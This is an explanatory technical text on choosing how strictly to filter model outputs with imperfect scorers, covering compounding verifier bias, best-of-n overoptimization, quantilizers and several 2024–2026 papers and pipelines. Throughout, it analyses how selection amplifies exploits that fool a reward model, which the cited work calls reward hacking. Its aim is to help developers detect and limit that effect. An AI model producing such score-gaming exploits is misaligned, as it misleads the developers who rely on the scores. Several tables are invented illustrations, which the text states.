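For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model's guesses average 9.75 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts guesses close to 10.15. Each round, the developers set the model's average to the average of the accepted guesses and keep the standard deviation at 1. The table shows the model's average, assuming unlimited samples.

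| Round | Accepts guesses within 2 of 10.15 | Accepts guesses within 1 of 10.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 9.84 | 10.03 |
| 2 | 9.92 | 10.12 |
| 3 | 9.97 | 10.14 |
| 4 | 10.01 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 10.12 | 10.15 |

The filter cuts off more guesses on the side farther from 10.15, which pulls the average towards that value. The laxer filter rejects only about 6% of guesses in the first round, yet by the tenth it has brought the model almost to the verifier's value. The model gets closest to the truth in round 4 with the laxer filter and in round 1 with the stricter one. Both models end up closer to the truth than they started, but farther from it than at their best. With a larger bias, they would end up farther from the truth than they started.

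Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in larger models too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the retrained generator reached 21.17, while a generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. The verifier was trained on up to 60,000 real images, so filtering could pass on information that the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse. Filtering may not improve a model much when the verifier has little information that the model lacks.

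This experiment also shows that real training falls far short of perfect compounding. Keeping 10% of the images in each of forty rounds would add up to 92 nats, leaving one original image in 10⁴⁰. A generator that had narrowed that far would be unlikely to produce a realistic range of digits, as this one did.

Yi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on the 12.5% of its news summaries that overlapped most with professional ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model retrained without a filter stayed near its starting score. They selected summaries with the same measure they used to test the model, so this experiment could not reveal a bias in that measure.

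### When the verifier is exact

A verifier without bias allows sustained improvement. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study regression with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts errors up to δ. The model adds random noise of size σ to its answers. If δ is small enough compared with σ and enough samples pass, each round multiplies the bound on the initial squared error by

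(2/9)(δ/σ)⁴.

Halving δ makes this factor 16 times smaller. In the long run, only a sampling error remains, which also shrinks with δ but grows if there are fewer samples. But if δ is large compared with σ, the number of rounds needed to reduce the initial error by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)².

This result depends on the noise. If a model's answers hardly vary, the filter mostly keeps questions that the model already answers well, and the model learns little from training on them. This may help explain why adjusting the sampling temperature helped B-STaR more than adjusting the threshold.

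Sheen and Zhou also tested a single round on real data, with a model that predicts people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. An intermediate threshold gave the best predictions when they fixed the number of generated samples. When they fixed the number of accepted samples instead, a strict threshold did best, so it probably did worse in the first test largely because it left too few samples to train on.

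Developers cannot tell from a verifier's judgments whether it is perfect. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a model trained for eight rounds and received the correct answer whenever an imperfect verifier rejected its own. The true error rate fell from 33% and levelled off at about 25%, but the error rate measured by the verifier was about 4.6%. The model never received corrections for wrong answers that the verifier accepted. With a perfect verifier, the error rate fell to zero.

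### Collapse onto the highest scores

The regression models keep a fixed amount of noise, so they cannot lose all their variety. A more flexible model can. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which people choose one of K samples and the next model learns to reproduce their choices. The chance of choosing a sample is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. As K grows, each round multiplies a sample's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so after t rounds

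p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t·r(x)).

Filtering for t rounds gives the optimal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a tenth of the penalty that corresponds to one round. Each additional round weakens the effective penalty, even though the filter never becomes stricter.

For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least

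((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. Progress continues as long as rewards vary, and in the end the model produces only samples with the highest reward. If these are exploits, the model will produce nothing else.

Mixing in real data at every round prevents complete collapse. In the earlier example where each round keeps half the answers, suppose that half of each training set is human-written answers without exploits. Filtering doubles the share of exploits among the model's answers, and adding the human answers halves it again, so it stays at 1% instead of reaching 64% after six rounds. The human answers also limit the improvement from filtering. ReST mixes in its original human translations to stop the model from drifting too far, though it applies the threshold to them as well.

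Fresh human judgements can drift if people get used to what the model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users whose preferences move towards the current model's output. Without reference data, a kind of answer that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. With a large enough share of reference data in every round, the model and its users settle into the same equilibrium wherever they started. Developers who retrain a scorer on their own users' ratings could therefore see its scores match the ratings more closely over time, partly because the users' preferences have changed.

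## Choosing how strict to be

The best filter setting depends on the mistakes a given scorer makes on a given model's answers. Developers can find it by grading some of the answers they are about to filter, which usually takes far fewer resources than training a model at every setting.

### Grading one pool by score band

The reference model first writes a large pool of answers, and the scorer rates all of them. One pool is enough for every setting, because a stricter threshold keeps a subset of what a laxer one keeps. The developers then sort the answers by score, divide them into bands, and have people grade a random sample from each band without seeing the scores. The bands should be narrower towards the top, because a strict filter keeps only the highest-scoring answers and a plain random sample would contain few of those.

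In this invented example, a model wrote 50 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. People graded 200 answers from each of seven bands on a scale from 0 to 10. The filter in each row keeps that row's band and all higher bands. The mean score is in standard deviations.

| Band | Mean grade in band | Filter | Mean score of kept answers | Mean grade of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 4.6 | None | 0 | 5.41 |
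| 25–50% from the top | 5.8 | Top 50% | 0.80 | 6.22 |
| 10–25% | 6.6 | Top 25% | 1.27 | 6.63 |
| 5–10% | 7.0 | Top 10% | 1.76 | 6.68 |
| 2–5% | 6.9 | Top 5% | 2.06 | 6.36 |
| 1–2% | 6.2 | Top 2% | 2.42 | 5.55 |
| Top 1% | 4.9 | Top 1% | 2.67 | 4.90 |

The last column is a weighted average of the bands. For the top 10%, it is (1 × 4.9 + 1 × 6.2 + 3 × 6.9 + 5 × 7.0)/10 = 6.68. The score rises with each row of the table, but the grade levels off after the top 25% and falls after the top 10%.

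If grades within a band have a standard deviation of 2, the top 10% leads the top 25% by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the two are effectively tied. The drop from 6.68 to 6.36 is nearly four times its standard error. The developers should therefore use the top 25%, which keeps 25,000 answers instead of 10,000 and lets exploits multiply less.

A judge model can grade answers more cheaply than people can, but it may share the scorer's errors, so people should grade at least the top bands. They should also read those answers for recurring exploits, because a rare exploit may barely change the average grade. If 1% of the answers in a band are exploits, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none.

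The grades describe the kept answers, and a model trained on them may behave differently. The next step is to fine-tune at a few settings near the best one, using training sets of equal size, and then to train on everything each filter keeps. People grade the trained models' answers to new prompts. These results are also invented:

| Filter | Grade after training on 5,000 examples | Grade after training on all kept examples |
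|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Top 25% | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Top 10% | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Top 5% | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The top 5% does worse than the top 25% even at equal size, so generating more answers would not fix the problem. The top 25% and top 10% again perform about equally, and the top 25% filter needs fewer generated answers for each one it keeps. The developers should test their final choice on prompts they did not use to make it, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

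### Finding the best n from the same grades

The grades also predict how well best-of-n would do, without any new answers. If a band covers ranks from a to b, the winner of best-of-n comes from it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Assuming that the bands look the same within each prompt, the predicted mean grade is 6.38 for best-of-5, 6.52 for best-of-10, 6.25 for best-of-30 and 5.47 for best-of-100. At best-of-100, 63% of the winners come from the top 1% of answers, and selection has lost nearly all its benefit.

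In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm called HedgeTune. They study selection when a model answers users, but the calculation applies equally to choosing training data. They call overoptimization "reward hacking" and the setting beyond which it begins the "hacking threshold".

Let Q(u) be the mean quality of answers at rank u. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of such an answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the mean quality of the winners is the integral of Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. To find the peak, HedgeTune sets the derivative with respect to n to zero:

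∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The bracket is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. At n = 10, the top 9.5% of answers are above this threshold. Raising n slightly shifts wins from answers below the threshold to answers above it, and at the best n this shift brings no gain. In the invented pool, the best n is about 10.4, which rounds to 10.

Quality must peak at some n above 1 if two conditions hold. Better answers must tend to rank higher, so that best-of-2 beats a single answer, and quality must fall with rank at the very top, so that increasing n eventually lowers quality. Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. That would leave the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues described.

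This claim is too broad. Suppose answers have a quality of 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Mean quality then peaks at 0.63 when n is 3, falls to 0.27 by n = 26, and climbs to 0.70 at about n = 255 before falling again. The curve has at most one peak if quality rises with rank up to some point and falls after that. Developers can compute mean quality at every n from the same grades, so they can plot the whole curve instead of trusting a single solution, which might be a trough.

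HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both a score and a measure of true quality, but it doesn't need access to the language model itself. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the quality measure from a judge model or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. Developers calibrate once, but would have to recalibrate after changing the scorer or the reference model. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about ten from the top 1%, too few to predict how best-of-100 will perform, so extra grades at the top help HedgeTune as much as they help the sweep.

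The first test of tuned selection used 60,000 answers to one prompt from a summarisation dataset, with scores deliberately made faulty so that, among the top-scoring answers, a higher score meant lower quality. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, tuned selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from around n = 50.

In a more realistic test, a larger reward model provided the gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The small scorers were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stricter, tuning the strictness found the peak. The best setting was no selection if a small scorer's ratings conflicted with the gold scores throughout. The test included no human ratings of the answers.

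The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the best. Strictness can vary smoothly because μ can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after conversion to ranks, the result is always within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution with the same mean score.

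Best-of-Poisson therefore raises the score efficiently, but it doesn't protect against the scorer's errors. In the experiments, its true reward rose and fell much as best-of-n's did. In the invented pool, Best-of-Poisson with an average of ten answers per prompt gives a mean grade of 6.49, slightly below the 6.52 for best-of-10.

### Limiting hidden costs

Grading can miss harms that are very rare or that show up only later, but a simple limit applies even to these. Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proved it for AI systems that choose actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. Taylor was concerned that a system told to make money on the stock market might find a highly profitable plan that also crashed the market. Taylor proposed using a quantilizer instead, which takes a trusted distribution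 of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected benefit, and picks at random from the top fraction q. A threshold filter does the same with a reference model's answers.

Suppose an answer x has a hidden cost c(x), which the score ignores and which is never negative. The filter makes each kept answer 1/q times as common, so

mean cost after filtering = (1/q) · Σ P(x)·c(x) over kept answers ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x)·c(x) over all answers.

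The inequality holds because adding the rejected answers back to the sum can only increase it. Keeping the top 10% therefore multiplies the average hidden cost by at most 10, and keeping the top 1% by at most 100.

For best-of-n, the factor is n, because the selected answer's cost can't exceed the total cost of all n answers, which is on average n times the cost of one. Top-k of n keeps k answers, whose average cost is at most 1/k of that total, so its factor is n/k. For all three filters, the factor is one divided by the acceptance rate.

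The acceptance rate is therefore a better guide to worst-case harm than the KL divergence. Best-of-10 and keeping the top 25% both have a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats, but best-of-10 could multiply a hidden harm by 10, while keeping the top 25% could multiply it by at most 4. MIRI reports that quantilizing is also optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. If no answer may become more than 1/q times as common, the mean score is highest when the top-scoring answers all become 1/q times as common and the rest are dropped, which is what a threshold does.

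The worst case occurred in the earlier example with one exploit in a hundred answers, where every exploit passed the threshold, so their share rose by exactly the factor the limit allows.

If the score captures everything except the hidden cost, developers can also use the limit as a guide to how strict to be. The guaranteed gain is the rise in mean score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost of an unfiltered answer and q is the acceptance rate. For normally distributed scores, this gain is largest at an acceptance rate of about 18% if k is 0.1 standard deviations of the score, and about 2.6% if k is 0.01. Developers only need to estimate the hidden cost of unfiltered answers, but that is still difficult if most of it comes from one disastrous answer in a million.

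The guarantee is relative to the reference model, so if that model often gives dangerous advice, even multiplying its harm by 4 may be unacceptable. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected benefit.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always takes the highest score, even when the runner-up is almost level. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the choice partly random. After drawing n answers, it picks answer i with a probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ/λ). A λ near 0 gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very large λ gives a random choice. (Khalaf and colleagues define λ the other way round, so that larger values are stricter.)

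In the ibuprofen example, the confident but dangerous Revision D scored highest of the four revisions, so best-of-4 always picks it, and the quality is 2.0. With λ = 1, soft selection picks D 66% of the time and the careful Revision A 24% of the time, which raises mean quality to 4.2. That is still below the 5.25 without filtering, so soft selection limits the damage from a bad scorer but doesn't make its ranking useful.

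As n grows with λ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With λ = 0.5 and 16 answers, the gap is at most 0.09 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 64,000 answers, because sinh² grows very quickly as λ shrinks. The method can therefore come close to the ideal solution cheaply only when selection is mild.

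Soft selection also limits hidden harms, because with scores between 0 and 1 it never makes an answer more than exp(1/λ) times as common, however large n is. That limit is 7.4 at λ = 0.5, while the limit for best-of-n grows with n. Both methods have an acceptance rate of 1/n, so the rate doesn't show how strict soft selection is.

In the tests by Khalaf and colleagues, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak quality even at values of n where plain best-of-n was past its peak. But developers then have to tune λ as well as n, and both need the same kind of calibration data. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best achievable quality when the scorer is wrong, a case it notes earlier theory had largely neglected.

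### Penalising reliance on rare answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much any selection method can achieve with an imperfect scorer. They measure the scorer's error by ε, the root mean square difference between score and true quality over the reference model's own answers.

Let w be the factor by which a filter multiplies an answer's probability. The amount by which the score overstates the kept answers' quality is the average of w × error over the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

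ε · √(average of w²).

A threshold that accepts a fraction a of answers gives those answers weight w = 1/a and the rest weight 0. The average of w² is then 1/a, so the scores overstate the average quality of the accepted answers by at most ε/√a. If scores are typically off by half a point (ε = 0.5), the overstatement is at most one point when keeping the top 25% and at most five points when keeping the top 1%. This limit does not require errors to be normally distributed or independent of quality.

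When w describes the target that selection tries to match, Huang and colleagues call the average of w² the coverage coefficient, C. A large C means that the target relies on answers the reference model rarely writes. They prove that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a shortfall from the target smaller than ε√C/4. Since this limit holds for every selection rule, lowering it requires a better scorer or a reference model that writes good answers more often.

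Best-of-n can come as close as theory allows if n is well chosen and the reference model meets a strict coverage condition. If n is too large, it provably overoptimizes. An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the average of w² instead of the KL divergence. The best weights then rise linearly with the score above a cut-off, rather than exponentially as they do under a KL penalty. The method approximates these weights by rejection sampling. Extra answers improve the approximation without making selection stricter, so quality does not decline as n grows.

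The comparison used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with several language models and an OpenAssistant reward model. As n grew, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off and, in some tests, reached a higher peak. Developers using the pessimistic method still have to choose how strict to be, but they do so by setting the strength of the penalty instead of n.

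### Keeping only reliable scores

A filter can discard the highest-scoring answers too. In the invented pool, the 8,000 answers between the top 2% and the top 10% have a mean grade of 6.96, better than any simple threshold achieves. The 23,000 answers between the top 2% and the top 25% average 6.73. Developers who add an upper cut-off should confirm the improvement with fresh grades, since they chose the bands by looking at the first set. Repairing the scorer would be better still, because the top band probably contains some excellent answers among the exploits.

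Zhang and Shen (2024), in *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation*, applied a related idea to reinforcement learning. They compared a reward model's scores with test results for programs written by a language model. High and low scores predicted correctness consistently, while middling scores did not. Their method, PF-PPO, generates five programs per prompt and trains on those whose scores are most likely to be reliable. The figures are percentages of problems solved on a single attempt:

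| Programs used in training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 | – |
| All five | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 | 0.886 |
| Best only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 | 0.454 |
| Best and one other at random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 | 0.841 |
| Best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 0.952 |

R² measures how well a straight line through the scores predicts actual correctness, after grouping programs with similar scores. A value of 1 would mean a perfect prediction. Zhang and Shen calculated it from the starting model's programs, so they could compare filters before running any reinforcement learning. Higher values generally went with better results, but keeping the best program and a random one produced a better model than keeping all five, despite a lower R². R² also tends to fall when a filter leaves only a narrow range of scores, even if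 the scorer is just as accurate there.

Training on only the best program gave the worst results of the four filters, but this isn't evidence against strict filtering for ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring programs less likely, so it benefits from seeing some, whereas fine-tuning would teach the model to write them. Checking which scores are reliable before training is useful for both methods, because the answer can differ between scorers. This scorer was reliable at high scores, where Bai and colleagues had found their preference model poorly calibrated.

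### What published pipelines report

Three pipelines published in 2026 differ in how they set and report strictness. The most informative, PayPal's *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained a shopping assistant to call the right software tools without reasoning at length about simple requests. It scores each response 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, then subtracts a penalty for long reasoning, which is larger for easier requests.

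For each request, they drew six answers, formed pairs, and accepted each pair with a probability that depended on the gap between its scores. They then trained with DPO, adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for stability. Changing one parameter made the filter stricter:

| Pairs accepted | Training pairs | Correct tool calls | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 96,000 | 84.1% | 237 |
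| 71% | 86,000 | 86.3% | 233 |
| 43% | 53,000 | 89.2% | 88 |
| 23% | 28,000 | 89.7% | 85 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 90.0% | 87 |

The strictest filter produced the most accurate model, using an eighth of the data that the laxest one kept. An acceptance rate of 43% was enough for most of the gain. The further 0.8 points could be due to chance, since the test had 2,510 tool calls, but the strictest setting also took less than a quarter of the training time. Ge and colleagues therefore had good reason to filter strictly in this case. Their score was based mainly on an exact check, so few mistakes could score high enough to pass a strict filter. The result may not hold for a reward model that judges open-ended answers.

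Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents. The developers sampled four answers with reasoning for each question and applied three filters. The final answer had to reach a threshold that varied by task, a critic model rejected incoherent or repetitive reasoning, and the developers favoured questions on which the surviving answers agreed. About a million examples remained. They ran one round and report that it was sufficient. The description of the filtering doesn't include an acceptance rate or compare thresholds, so readers can't tell whether a stricter or laxer filter would have worked better.

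The third pipeline trains agents that search the web. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first ran the model on every question four times and dropped the questions it always or never solved. It then sampled another set of attempts at each remaining question and kept the correct attempt with the lowest combined measure of tool calls and tokens. This is best-of-n among correct answers, using a measure that a program can compute exactly.

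The first step removes many hard questions. If the model solves a question one time in ten, four runs have only a 34% chance of including both a success and a failure. In the second step, the shortest correct attempt may be a lucky guess that skipped necessary research.

Fine-tuning alone gave mixed results. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing search agent, its accuracy on one test rose from 71.3% to 77.0% and its average number of tool-call rounds fell from 14.3 to 10.2. On another test, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.0% and the number of rounds rose slightly. Xie and colleagues got more consistent savings after adding reinforcement learning. They explain why they filter for efficiency, but their comparison of final models does not show whether keeping the best two or three attempts would have been better than keeping one.

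### Where to start the sweep

Before they have any grades, developers have to decide how many answers to generate. They have more reason to plan for a strict filter when the checker is accurate and each answer takes little compute to generate. If the checker never passes a wrong answer, the only drawbacks of tightening it are more computing time and some loss of variety. Short answers with an exact check are the easiest case, because a developer can generate enough of them to discard 99 out of 100 and still keep several for each prompt.

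The filter should be laxer when the scorer is weak. A weak scorer may still recognise refusals, broken code and answers to the wrong question, and removing these can bring much of the benefit. In the invented pool, discarding the bottom half of the answers gives 64% of the gain from the best threshold. A stricter filter relies on the scorer to tell good answers from excellent ones, which is harder, and the possible overstatement of quality grows in proportion to 1/√a.

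Developers who plan several rounds have another reason to be lenient. Three rounds that each keep 10% of the outputs could multiply a hidden harm by 1,000. Each round would have to keep at least 46% to limit the overall increase to a factor of 10. Developers should also grade a new sample in every round, because the band that was safe for the first model's answers may be full of exploits in the third model's.

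When prompts or generations are scarce, selecting within each prompt is safer than using a pool-wide threshold. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, keeping the top 5% of the pool leaves examples for at most 400 prompts, while best-of-8 keeps one example for every prompt. If the best-of-8 winners are often graded as exploits, keeping the top 3 of 8 instead triples the training set and lowers the most that selection can multiply hidden flaws from 8 times to 2.7 times, but it also lets in more mediocre answers.
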